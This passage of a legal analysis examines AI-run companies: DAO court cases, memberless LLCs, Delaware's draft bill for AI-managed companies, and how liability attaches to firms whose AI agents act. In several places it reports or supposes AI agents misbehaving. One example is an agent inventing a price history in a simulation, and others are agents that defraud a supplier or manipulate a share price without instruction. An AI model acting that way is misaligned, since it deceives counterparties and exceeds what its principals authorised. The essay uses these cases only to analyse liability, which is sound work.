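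The Marshall Islands recognised DAOs in 2022, but the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* concludes that neither the Marshall Islands' law nor Wyoming's deals with a fully autonomous company. The legislation is generally written for DAOs whose members are people who vote, so it does not fit one in which an AI agent makes every decision.

### When nobody registers a company

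Many DAOs never registered anywhere. American courts have allowed lawsuits against such DAOs, although users sometimes assumed that no one could sue them. In 2021, the two founders of a cryptocurrency trading platform transferred control of it from their LLC to a DAO, later called Ooki, and told users that this would protect the platform from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices US derivatives markets, sued the DAO the following year for offering illegal trading.

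A federal judge in California held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people with a common purpose, and that the CFTC could sue it under its own name. The agency had delivered the lawsuit through the platform's online help box and discussion forum. The judge also required the agency to notify the founders, who held voting tokens. Nobody defended the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. The founders had already paid $250,000 to settle related charges, in which the CFTC treated them as personally responsible for the DAO's violations.

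BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) describes the Ooki judgment as a precedent for liability but not for standing. The court treated the DAO as a "person" that had broken the law but did not give it a company's rights. The precedent is also fairly weak, because a default judgment does not test the losing side's arguments.

The ruling in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) was more threatening to investors. Lido lets holders of the cryptocurrency ether pool it to earn rewards. A man who had lost money on Lido's own tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought them. Another federal judge in California held that the complaint described a general partnership, which people can form by running a business together for profit, even if they don't intend to create one. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts. The judge dismissed the claims against one firm but let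 those against the other three continue, because the complaint alleged that they had helped run Lido. He ruled only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and did not decide whether they were true.

In both cases the software carried out the group's decisions, and the court attributed the business to the people who made those decisions. A court would probably do the same if an AI agent ran an unregistered shop for three friends who shared the profits. Registering an LLC would protect the friends because the company would owe the debts. The cases therefore give founders a strong reason to register, but they give little guidance on an LLC whose founder has withdrawn.

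### How much is already lawful

An AI agent can lawfully run nearly all of an American LLC's business if a human or a company remains as its member. Firms already sell this arrangement. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announces a service through which an agent can form an LLC and open the company's bank account in one conversation. An agent called Manfred has reportedly filed its own incorporation papers (da Costa, *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*). But filing papers does not make an agent the owner, since only a legal person can be a member.

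Two LLCs that own each other are the strongest arrangement without a human, because they satisfy the wording of the statutes. The memberless LLC depends on a contested reading of the dissolution rules and is safest in New York and Virginia. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement, or on a corporation like LoPucki's. The first case will probably come from a creditor or an injured customer. Unlike Bayern's neighbours, they would give the court a reason to look for an owner.

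Banks may be a greater obstacle than courts. US banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening its first account, and under either construction there is no such person. A founder could open the account before withdrawing, or the company could use cryptocurrency, but either would make it harder to deal with ordinary suppliers. The business must also cover its own costs, with no owner to rescue it. Andon Market had not covered its costs, even with the backing of a human company.

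Recent proposals for AI-run companies still require an owner. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp" that AI agents would run but humans would own, so that each agent's actions could be traced to someone. Delaware's draft bill would also require an owner, called a member, who would have to keep the company adequately funded.

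## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI agents

A draft bill in Delaware would explicitly permit companies managed by AI agents, called Artificial Intelligence Companies (AICs). Founders can now attempt to create such companies only through gaps in LLC law. Unlike Bayern's memberless LLC, an AIC would always need an owner, and at first it could exist only as a temporary experiment under state supervision.

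### From a resolution to a draft

The draft began with House Joint Resolution 7 (HJR 7), which directed the state's Artificial Intelligence Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents. In a sandbox, businesses try something new under supervision while the state lifts some of its rules. According to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), the resolution had its first action on 25 June 2025 and passed the next day, and the governor signed it on 23 July. Creating the sandbox would still take "actual legislation", according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), which encourages interested companies to contact the officials designing the programme.

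The Delaware AI Commission's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes two groups that then worked on the design. One was a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan, a commission member, and the other was a group that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed. The result is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, identifies John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, as the principal drafter.

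Norm Ai, the company John Nay runs, played a part in the bill, but it is unclear how much of the text the firm wrote. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan to the public in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Norm Ai's website describes that article as announcing the firm's partnership with the state. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, describes the bill as drafted alongside Norm Ai and reports that the firm was valued at $1.2 billion in June.

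Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. It would then need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. Nobody appears to have published a revised draft, so the provisions below may well change.

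### Getting permission

Harrow, the Delaware company with 200 hardware shops, could apply. Suppose it wants an AI agent to sell tools and heaters wholesale to building firms, through a subsidiary called Harrow Trade AIC.

Harrow's application would go to a Sandbox Committee with ten voting members: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, four people appointed by the Governor and two appointed by the Secretary of State (§ 8002). Harrow would have to describe the risks to its trading partners and the public, its testing plan, and how it would wind the test down. It would also have to swear that it can shut off the agent, and prove that both it and the new company have enough capital (§ 8005). The committee would normally have 30 days to decide and could extend that once by another 30 days. Harrow could not appeal a rejection.

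Harrow could also list the Delaware laws it wants to be exempt from during the test. The agency that enforces a law can veto an exemption from it. Exemptions cannot cover criminal or consumer protection law, and applicants stay liable for civil damages (§ 8003(d)). Callahan and another commission member told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions applicants would request. Zeberkiewicz expects AICs to do almost anything that companies do. When the site's reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try. The plant would still need a federal license, since Delaware can waive only its own rules.

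### How an AIC would operate

Harrow would form the company by filing a public certificate that names Harrow as the company's member and includes a "statement of purpose", a reasonably detailed description of the business. An AIC has exactly one member, and no AIC may be the member of another (§§ 81-201 and 81-401).

The draft's AIC provisions would let a human be the member, but the sandbox rules admit only Delaware entities and define "entity" to exclude individuals (§ 8001(8)). Every AIC would therefore belong to another company or a similar body during the trial. That owner could be an LLC with one human behind it, or with none if the committee did not look closely. The member must designate a human representative, but this person only acts on the member's behalf and owes the AIC no duty under the draft. The registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC, must keep a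 human officer or manager at a Delaware office during business hours so that someone is there to receive a lawsuit (§ 81-109).

The AIC would be the legal person and the AI agent would be its manager, although headlines such as The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* suggest that the software itself would become a legal person. The draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only where that word refers to the manager (§ 81-102(22)). This lets the agent serve as manager, a role that Delaware's other statutes bar software from holding, but does not let it own anything.

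Harrow would have to summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training" in the operating agreement. It could then alter or retrain the agent without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stayed correct (§ 81-205(c)). A vague summary would stay correct through many changes, so the value of this rule depends on how much detail officials require.

The manager must document "any action" it takes in a signed record (§ 81-301(c)). If Harrow Trade's agent took 2,000 decisions a day, a two-year test would produce about 1.46 million records, which Harrow would have to keep for at least two more years. The records would show that the agent dropped a supplier on a certain day, but the draft does not require the agent to record why, so claimants who need to prove what it was trying to do would still need other evidence.

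Before dealing with a trading partner, or "counterparty", the AIC must disclose who owns it, that the member has a liability shield, that the state does not endorse the test, and when the test will end (§ 8008). Any counterparty that goes ahead accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear all disputes about the transaction.

Section 8007(b) allows an AIC to test its innovation only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. Harrow Trade could therefore sell heaters to a building firm but not to a homeowner. Andon Market, where Luna sells candles to walk-in customers, could not take part as it stands. It is less clear whether an AIC could hire an individual, since an employee may not count as someone with whom the company is testing its product. The drafters may not have intended the limit to be so strict, because they also preserved consumer protection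 law.

The June draft makes an AIC's manager an agent of the company and leaves the rest to ordinary law. The Innovation Attorney describes the bill as binding an AIC to a contract only if the agent's compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority, but the draft contains no such condition. It does limit the company's powers to its statement of purpose (§ 81-204), and it treats outsiders as knowing whatever the public filings contain (§ 81-103(d)). If Harrow Trade's agent ordered a shipload of onions, the company could argue that it had no power to buy them and that the seller should have known. Modern company law has largely abolished this defence, because companies used it to get out of bad bargains.

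### How a test would end

Each test may last up to 24 months, but the sandbox runs for 30 months, so a company that registers more than six months after the sandbox opens would not get the full 24 months.

Patibanda-Sanchez, or an official she designates, would administer the programme and could suspend a test at once and order the AIC dissolved. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law, departed from the approved plan or acted against the interests of the state or its residents (§ 8009(e)). Harrow could appeal only to the committee she chairs. These powers are broad and subject to little outside control, but they suit an AI manager, which can make thousands of decisions in the time it takes lawyers to prepare for a hearing.

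An AIC also dissolves when its member chooses to dissolve it, or whenever it has no member (§ 81-601). The second rule blocks Bayern's construction. If Harrow went bankrupt, it would cease to be the member, and Harrow Trade would dissolve even if its business was healthy. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, acted unlawfully or outside its purpose, or had no AI agent for 30 days. If Harrow Trade lost its agent, Harrow would have to run the company itself until it designated another.

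The timetable has a flaw that the legislature will presumably fix. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment, and officials could take up to six months to start the programme. If they took all six, the sandbox and the Act would end together. The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, so the Act could expire before the report is due. It could also expire before the two-year duty to keep records has run its course. Courts commonly preserve claims that arose before a statute lapsed, but the draft has no rule about what happens to a surviving AIC or its creditors.

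### Who could enforce the duties

Under § 81-206, the operating agreement binds the company, the member and the AI agent, and the company or the member may enforce it. Because the agent is software with no property, Harrow would in practice enforce the agreement by correcting or replacing the agent rather than suing it.

The draft gives the agent no fiduciary duties. Under § 81-405, the member owes the AIC loyalty and care. Suppose Harrow, the member of Harrow Trade, uses the company's cash to pay the rent on Harrow's own shops, and building firms that paid in advance never receive their tools. Harrow has probably been disloyal to Harrow Trade, and the claim belongs to the company. But § 81-702 allows "only the member" to sue in the company's name, so only Harrow could bring the claim.

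An ordinary company has other shareholders who can bring a derivative suit. An AIC has none. Nor could the building firms easily step in. In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court applied a similar limit in the state's LLC statute literally and turned away a creditor of an insolvent LLC. The creditors would have a few other routes:

- They could enforce the member's duty to put capital into the company (§ 81-403(c)).
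- They could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company or order another remedy (§ 81-601).
- If the company entered federal bankruptcy, a trustee could probably take over its claims against the member, whatever § 81-702 provides.

An AIC must reimburse its member for liabilities that come with being the member, but not for those that arise from a breach of the member's duty under § 81-405 or from unlawful payouts (§ 81-704). A disloyal member would at least have to bear its own costs.

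Harrow's shareholders could also sue its directors for failing to supervise the subsidiary, under the same demanding rules that apply to the rest of Harrow's business. If the member is instead an LLC with a single owner, nobody is in the shareholders' position. The duty of care is then close to a duty the owner owes itself, and creditors, who most need it performed, cannot sue directly for its breach.

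### What a court would presume about the agent

The most unusual provisions deal with the agent's state of mind. Under § 81-103(e), a court would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training.

This presumption would help a defrauded supplier considerably. Suppose Harrow Trade's agent invents a price history during a negotiation, as Opus 5.5 did in Andon Labs' simulation. A supplier suing an ordinary company would have to show that somebody knew the history was false, but a court would presume that an AIC knew unless the company showed otherwise. The draft uses "presumed" here and "deemed" for facts in public filings, which suggests that an AIC could rebut the presumption with evidence.

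The words "can derive" are broad, however. The agents in Project Vend nearly agreed to an unlawful contract for onions, apparently without noticing the statute that bans it. A model trained on American law could probably have found the answer if someone had asked, so an AIC in that position would presumably count as knowing the law. The law does not ordinarily treat a human manager as knowing everything she could have worked out. A better model can also derive more, so its owner is presumed to know more. Owners might respond by having their agents check more carefully, which is the desirable result, or by choosing a weaker agent.

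Under section 81-103(f), a court would presume that the agent intended every act it took and every consequence that an "ordinarily prudent individual" would reasonably have foreseen. Lawyers normally use this foreseeability test for negligence. Suppose the agent tells a building firm that a heater is safe 30 centimetres from a wall, when the manual requires a metre, and the wall catches fire. A prudent person would have foreseen the fire, so the court would presume that the agent intended it, though the agent had probably just made a mistake.

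The presumption could hurt the people it seems designed to help, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured intended, and an insurer might use the presumption to refuse to pay for the fire. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a commentary on directors' and officers' insurance, calls the AIC an entirely new challenge for that industry. Unlike the rule on knowledge, the rule on intention mentions only the agent, so a claimant would need the general law of attribution to treat the intention as Harrow Trade's own.

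### The member's shield

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to enter the sandbox is a liability shield like the one an LLC gives its owners. Section 81-303(a) contains the ordinary rule that the company alone is liable for its debts. Under Section 81-303(c), if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of an act, the member is also not liable for that act under the law of agency or merely because the AIC was its "instrumentality".

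The owner of an ordinary LLC has less certain protection from liability, but does not normally have to put in a minimum amount of capital. A creditor may ask a court to disregard an LLC that its owner treated as a mere instrument, which lawyers call piercing the veil, though courts seldom agree. An AIC's member accepts a capital requirement in return for more certain protection. If the capital falls short, the member loses that added protection but is not automatically liable. A claimant must still persuade a court to pierce the veil or to find that the AIC acted as the member's agent.

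The shield has two express exceptions, which apply regardless of how much capital the company has. The member is liable if it "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of law", or if it caused or allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the statement of purpose (§ 81-303(d)).

The draft defines "willful" to include a person who "should have known" that the conduct was of a prohibited kind (§ 81-102(29)). This lowers the standard to something like carelessness, because lawyers usually reserve the word for a person who knows that conduct is unlawful or recklessly ignores the question. Suppose Harrow Trade's agent breaks federal law by selling heaters that the manufacturer has recalled, while the recall notice is in the agent's inbox. A court would presume that the agent knew of the notice, so the violation would be willful.

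Whether Harrow must pay then depends on the word "used". Harrow could argue that it used the AIC to sell heaters lawfully and that the agent broke the law by itself. A claimant could answer that the definition refers to the knowledge of "the person committing the violation", which here is the agent or the AIC, and that Harrow used the company for the very sales that broke the law. The claimant's reading would expose the member to liability for nearly every violation of a statute by a capable agent. Under Harrow's reading, a member is safe as long as it gives the agent general instructions and does not learn how it carries them out. Neither reading is far-fetched, but a court would probably prefer Harrow's, because the claimant's would leave members little protection from liability.

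The purpose exception gives members a reason to write the statement of purpose broadly. If the statement covers "the wholesale of building supplies", an agreement with a rival to fix the price of drills arguably still falls within it, even though the agreement is unlawful. The committee approves each test, so it could insist on narrow statements.

Even a complete liability shield would not cover Harrow's own conduct, because section 81-302(c) preserves a member's liability under other law for what it does itself. If Harrow's engineers had seen the agent give out wrong safety distances and launched it anyway, an injured person could sue Harrow for its own negligence.

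### Who pays for $6 million of harm

The value of the liability shield depends on the capital rules, which contain the draft's most serious ambiguity. An AIC is adequately capitalized if it meets five conditions (§ 81-102(1)). It must be able to continue as a going concern, have sufficient capital for its business, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must exceed its total liabilities plus a "minimum capital amount" that the Secretary of State sets. Its cash and similar holdings must at least equal that minimum amount.

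The draft gives no figure for the minimum, so this example uses $1 million. Harrow Trade has assets of $2.5 million, of which $1.5 million is cash, and owes $0.5 million. Its assets exceed the required $1.5 million and its cash exceeds $1 million. In this example, it also meets the other three conditions. Then a heater installed too close to a wall starts a fire in a block of flats, and the residents suffer $6 million of harm for which Harrow Trade is liable. No recall was in force, Harrow was not careless itself, and selling heaters was within the company's purpose.

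| | Before the fire | After the fire | After a top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $2.5m | $2.5m | Just over $7.5m |
| Liabilities | $0.5m | $6.5m | $6.5m |
| Liabilities plus minimum capital | $1.5m | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| Does the company meet the asset test? | Yes | No | Yes |

The shield appears to hold because Section 81-303(c) tests the company's capital at the time of the act, and Harrow Trade had enough when its agent gave the bad advice. Its creditors would share $2.5 million against claims of $6.5 million, or about 38 cents on the dollar. The residents would receive about $2.3 million and lose the other $3.7 million. They might receive slightly less, because the company could lawfully have paid Harrow $0.5 million the day before the fire and still had the minimum in cash.

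Other provisions support the opposite result. Section 81-402(b) requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the company for these contributions and lets a creditor enforce the obligation. After the fire, Harrow Trade has $2.5 million in assets but needs more than $7.5 million to pass the test. A resident could therefore sue to make Harrow contribute just over $5 million. The company could then pay everybody in full and have a little over $1 million left.

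Harrow would have several arguments against paying. Section 81-303(a) protects the member from liability for the company's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". That protection would be almost pointless if a resident who could not sue Harrow for the harm could still make Harrow fund the payment. Harrow could also dissolve the AIC and cite § 81-604(d), which limits a member's liability for certain claims against a dissolved company to the assets the member received after dissolution. Finally, "keep" might require Harrow to cover ordinary trading losses but not to rebuild the company after a disaster.

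The residents could reply that they are enforcing Harrow's own debt to Harrow Trade, not making Harrow liable for Harrow Trade's debt. A legislature that requires a member to maintain capital, and expressly lets creditors enforce that requirement, must intend it to apply when the money has run out. The draft defines adequate capital "as of any date of determination", expressly counts contingent liabilities, and has no exception for sudden losses.

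The residents might also dispute that the company had enough capital before the fire. Courts often value a contingent liability, a debt that may or may not arise, by multiplying its size by its probability. Harrow Trade had $1 million more than the asset test required, so it would have failed if the chance of a $6 million loss was above one in six, and few businesses run a risk that high. The requirement of "sufficient capital" for the business is vaguer and may help the residents more, because a judge who has just heard about a $6 million fire may find it hard to believe that $2 million of net assets was ever enough.

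Drafting history would favour Harrow, because Zeberkiewicz has said the purpose is to protect owners. But the creditor's right is specific and clearly worded, and neither side's reading fits every provision. Jenkins (2026), writing on a corporate lawyers' website, notes that the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether the entity would give its owners the protection they expect. The legislature could settle the matter by adding a sentence on whether the duty to top up includes losses that the AIC causes to others. If it does, an AIC's owner has about as much protection as a partner in a partnership. Otherwise, victims bear most of a large loss.

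Even if the residents won, they could collect only what the member was able to pay. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized, but the draft does not clearly require a member to stay that way. If Harrow had placed an LLC with modest assets between itself and Harrow Trade, the residents could win an order for $5 million against an owner that could not pay it.

### The case for a trial

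Supporters think AI agents are already doing business and that the law should be able to identify them. In their Fortune commentary, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal entity makes an agent's conduct traceable and creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They add that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation also met resistance before many states adopted them. At a June meeting of the state committee studying the issue, Callahan said that Morgan Stanley is giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms and that no party is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong, according to Spotlight Delaware.

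The Morgan Stanley example works against Callahan's argument. A bank that lets software trade on its behalf is an obvious defendant, and it has far more money than any AIC would need to hold. The same is true at Andon Market, where a worker or supplier can sue Andon Labs. If those businesses moved their agents into AICs, claimants would be suing a company that might have $2 million instead of the business with all its assets.

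The AIC looks better when compared with its owner's current alternatives. Harrow can already form an LLC, put very little money in it and have staff follow whatever an agent recommends, without anyone outside knowing. An AIC would have to carry the label in its name, disclose its owner, hold capital, record its agent's acts and prove that somebody can shut it down. Supporters therefore have a good case on traceability, as long as owners choose the AIC over an ordinary LLC. The shield gives owners a reason to choose it, and Delaware may have to offer some shield to get this information.

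Patibanda-Sanchez also wants evidence. According to Spotlight Delaware, she said the point of testing is to avoid introducing the AIC "not knowing what's going to happen", and that officials hope to make it permanent law if it works. A two-year trial could show whether capital requirements are workable, how often agents exceed their purpose, and what a usable record looks like. It would provide weaker evidence about rare disasters. If one AIC in a hundred caused a catastrophic loss over two years, a trial with twenty companies would have about an 82% chance of recording no such loss.

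### Objections

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he wants details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and that he warned of possible federal legislation to restrict state AI initiatives. Meyer's office was reviewing the letter. The request does not by itself stop the state from going ahead. But the draft mentions no safety assessment of the agent itself. It asks applicants to describe risks and requires an "adequate understanding of the innovation". The committee could interpret that phrase as requiring tests, or it could accept a well-written form as sufficient.

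Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed excessively generous and that its supporters had not justified it sufficiently, according to TechSpot's summary of his remarks. Jenkins asks why anyone would protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Limited liability already protects the owners of companies that make explosives, so danger alone is not enough reason to deny it. Baker's point about justification is harder to answer. The usual defence of limited liability is that it lets people invest in businesses that others manage. In an ordinary company, those managers can themselves be sued, dismissed or disqualified for misconduct. In an AIC, the shield would protect the only party besides the company that a court could make pay, and that party also chooses the agent. Whether the shield is generous depends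 on how the top-up provisions are interpreted.

The draft would also exempt many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, as Quinn points out. The exemption, in Section 8011, covers whatever applicants and participants submit to the regulators, including their periodic reports. Officials may share these records with other agencies, and prosecutors may use them, but journalists and competitors could not obtain them under the Act. GovTech reports that Callahan had promised a process with "the public, involved from the start". Some confidentiality is reasonable, because companies would not willingly submit details of their software if rivals could read them, but it is harder to justify for accident reports. The committee may publish interim results but need not, so for most of the trial the public could be unable to learn whether anything had gone wrong.

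The exemption would do less harm to someone who sues, because it applies to the copies that regulators hold, and a claimant could still demand the originals from the AIC in litigation. The company's certificate would also be public. The order listing the laws the company is exempt from would probably be public too, since the committee creates it itself, but the bill would be better if it said so.

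The Next Web objects that the Secretary of State, who would run the programme, wrote the plan with the founder of Norm Ai, the firm building it. Norm Ai sells AI tools for legal compliance, so it could profit if companies needed such tools to take part. But practising lawyers with paying clients have long helped to write Delaware's company law, and people who build these systems know things that officials do not. The number of roles the Secretary would hold is more troubling. She would also chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital amount. Her department would collect the fees, and she has told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to state revenues. She could not decide an application alone, because approval would take six of the ten votes. However, the draft neither requires committee members to disclose their interests nor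 bars Norm Ai from applying.

The money may matter less than either side suggests. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so ten thousand of them would bring in $10 million, compared with the more than $2 billion Delaware already collects from companies. The sandbox will probably attract far fewer, so the state's financial incentive is mainly the revenue a permanent law might bring later.

The objection about harm to people who have no dealings with the company has the least adequate reply. A building firm that buys from Harrow Trade receives the disclosures and can demand a guarantee from Harrow, ask for a lower price or buy elsewhere. The residents of the burned flats received no disclosures and did not choose to deal with Harrow Trade. An applicant must describe the risks to people who are not counterparties, but § 8006(e) requires the committee to decide only whether the plan protects counterparties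 if the test fails. An AIC may buy liability insurance but does not have to.

Supporters could reply that the committee can attach conditions to any approval, so it could require insurance for a company that sells heaters and waive it for one that writes code. The Secretary of State might also be able to set a higher minimum capital amount for dangerous businesses, although the draft leaves it unclear whether the amount can vary by company. Both answers depend on officials using their discretion to protect people who are not parties to the application. A compulsory insurance rule, with cover that increases with the harm the business could do, would protect the residents without relying on that discretion, and insurers would price the agent's risks before a fire happened.

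## When a company answers for what its AI agent did

If Harrow itself had sold the heater that burned the flats, the residents could not use Delaware's draft rule, under which a court would presume that an AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. They would depend on attribution, the rules under which an act, knowledge or an intention counts as the company's own. Courts developed these rules for companies that act through people. A company has no mind, so a judge finds a human who had the relevant thought and treats it as the company's.

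How easily a company can be held responsible for what its AI agent did depends on what the claim requires a human to have done or thought. A company can make a contract by doing little more than sending a message, but negligence requires carelessness, and many crimes require someone who meant to do wrong. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) working paper, Petrin (2026) expects existing doctrines to adapt to most harm that AI causes, but sees strain in those that depend on one person's fault or state of mind.

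### Contracts

When Harrow's AI agent orders 40,000 patio heaters from a wholesaler, Harrow should not be able to escape the order by arguing that no human being at the company agreed to it. American agency law treats a computer program as an "instrumentality", a means by which a person acts. On that view, the order is Harrow's own, just as a letter typed on Harrow's typewriter would be. Petrin confirms that only human beings and legal entities can be agents in the legal sense, so the software itself is not Harrow's legal agent.

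Treating the agent as a tool helps the wholesaler. Suppose Harrow has instructed the agent never to spend more than $50,000 on one order. If a human buyer ignored that limit, Harrow could say that the buyer had no authority. The wholesaler would then have to show *apparent authority*, meaning that Harrow had led it to reasonably believe the buyer could place the order. Harrow can't make the same argument about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The limit is a setting on Harrow's own equipment, and the wholesaler had no way of seeing it.

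Some scholars want courts to recognise AI systems as true legal agents, so that companies answer for them as they do for people. For contracts, this could backfire, because it would let Harrow argue that the agent had exceeded its authority. Petrin doubts that apparent authority would then help the wholesaler, because there is no precedent for applying it when the supposed agent is not a person, and outsiders would struggle to show that relying on software was reasonable.

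He also warns that the idea of an instrument may fit less well as systems become harder to predict. Nobody at Harrow chose to buy heaters in the way a typist chooses the words of a letter. But Harrow did decide to let software place orders, and it could have capped its payment card. It seems fair that Harrow should bear the cost of the unexpected order, rather than a wholesaler who only filled it.

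Treating an AI agent as a company's instrument works less well when a case depends on what somebody knew. Suppose the wholesaler's pricing program misplaces a decimal point and offers $150 heaters for $1.50. Harrow's agent writes in its log that the price must be a mistake, then buys 40,000. Courts commonly release a seller from a bargain if the buyer knew about such an error. But Harrow's staff didn't know about this one, and an instrument can't know anything, so on a strict view Harrow gets $6 million of heaters for $60,000.

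A court could avoid this result by counting the information in the agent's log as Harrow's knowledge. It could also ask what the people who set up the agent knew or expected, but they may never have thought about pricing errors. Using the log fits the facts better, though it means treating the software as more than a passive tool.

Companies also answer for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. Petrin finds that judges in other cases about AI systems that supply information also treat the output as coming from the business behind the system, and then look at what that business did or failed to do.

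### Injuries to outsiders

Suppose a human sales assistant at Harrow tells a builder that a heater is safe 30 centimetres from a wall. The manual requires a metre, but the assistant didn't check it, and the heater starts a fire. Because the assistant was careless while doing Harrow's work, Harrow is *vicariously liable*, which means it must pay for its employee's wrong even if it chose and trained him well.

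If an AI agent gives the same advice, there is no careless employee, because the law reserves the role of agent or employee for persons, as it does with contracts. The residents must therefore show that a human elsewhere in the company did something wrong, or that Harrow itself was negligent.

According to Petrin, a company in Britain or Canada is liable outside contract only if an individual did wrong, except where the law imposes strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The wrong is the company's own if the individual is senior enough to count as its "directing mind", and the company may be vicariously liable for the wrongs of less senior people. If nobody can identify an individual who did wrong, the claim fails. Some American courts are more flexible and will treat the combined acts or knowledge of several employees as the company's.

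There is usually some human failure to find. Petrin lists design, training, testing, disclosure, warning, selection, deployment and supervision as places to look. Anthropic fixed much of Claudius's bad pricing by making it check costs before it quoted a price. The residents' lawyer would ask why nobody at Harrow had made its agent check the manual before giving a safety distance, whether anyone had tested the agent on safety questions, and what Harrow did after the first complaint.

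Courts have been willing to hear claims of this kind. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), parents alleged that a chatbot had caused their child's suicide. A federal court in Florida held that releasing the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk, and therefore a duty to take precautions against it. The parties later settled. Courts have also let claims against makers of autonomous vehicles proceed when the plaintiffs described a design flaw and connected it to the crash.

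The cases do not make companies liable for every error. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a suit over allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. Petrin concludes from such cases that releasing a system known to make mistakes is not enough for liability. Warnings, disclaimers and the care taken to reduce errors also matter. Harrow could put a notice on its website telling customers to check every distance in the manual. The notice would help Harrow defend against a claim by the builder, who could have read it, but would help much less against claims by residents who never saw it.

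If Harrow was careful, the residents may get nothing. Suppose Harrow tested the agent on 2,000 safety questions, and the agent answered them all correctly. Harrow also required it to consult the manual and had an employee check a sample of its answers every day. The agent then misreads one badly scanned page. If a human assistant had carelessly misread the page, Harrow would have been liable, however well it had trained him. Replacing the assistant with software therefore removes some of Harrow's liability.

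This is a serious argument for treating AI systems like employees, at least when they harm someone. In Petrin's account, a system with enough decision-making power could count as one of the company's organs, like its board, so its acts would be the company's own. A system with less power could count as a subordinate, and the company would be vicariously liable for its acts. Luna, which ran a whole shop, might qualify as an organ of a company that owned only that shop, while a program that reorders paint would be a subordinate.

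Petrin is not persuaded that courts need this yet. Somebody would have to show that the software had committed a wrong and had acted within its assigned tasks, and neither concept is easy to apply to software. He also thinks careful companies will rarely cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. That may be true of any one company, but a large retailer's agent might answer a million questions a year, and even good testing would leave some dangerous answers at that volume.

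Deciding whether software has done wrong may be easier than it looks. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a "Fictive Approach", in which a court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This is easy in the heater example, because we know what a careful sales assistant does. It is harder when an agent does something no human could do, so LawAI would rather give agents legal duties of their own.

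Strict liability would avoid these questions, because the residents would need to prove only that Harrow's agent caused the fire. Petrin objects that AI is not dangerous in itself, since the risks of a heater adviser and a playlist generator have little in common. Petrin would accept strict liability only for particular uses. Vicarious liability for AI would be narrower, because Harrow would be liable only for answers that would be careless if a person gave them.

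California has a more modest rule, AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Harrow could not defeat a claim there by saying that the agent chose the 30 centimetres by itself. But a claimant who relies on negligence still has to prove fault, which includes identifying what the company should have done.

### Offences that require intent

Suppose Harrow's agent sends a supplier an invented price history, as Opus 5.5 did in Andon Labs' simulation, and saves Harrow $400,000. A prosecutor considers charging Harrow with fraud. The agent's log shows that it made up the figures, but nobody on Harrow's staff knew.

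In the United States, a company can be guilty of a crime that someone commits on its behalf within the scope of their job. But this liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", as quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, and software does not have intent as criminal law ordinarily understands it. The article's example is a small securities firm whose agent trades when the human traders are unavailable. Prosecutors could point to a trader's intent if the trader told the agent to manipulate a share price. But if the trader told it only to make money and the agent manipulated the price without being told to, they could show only that the trader supervised it badly, which is not the same offence.

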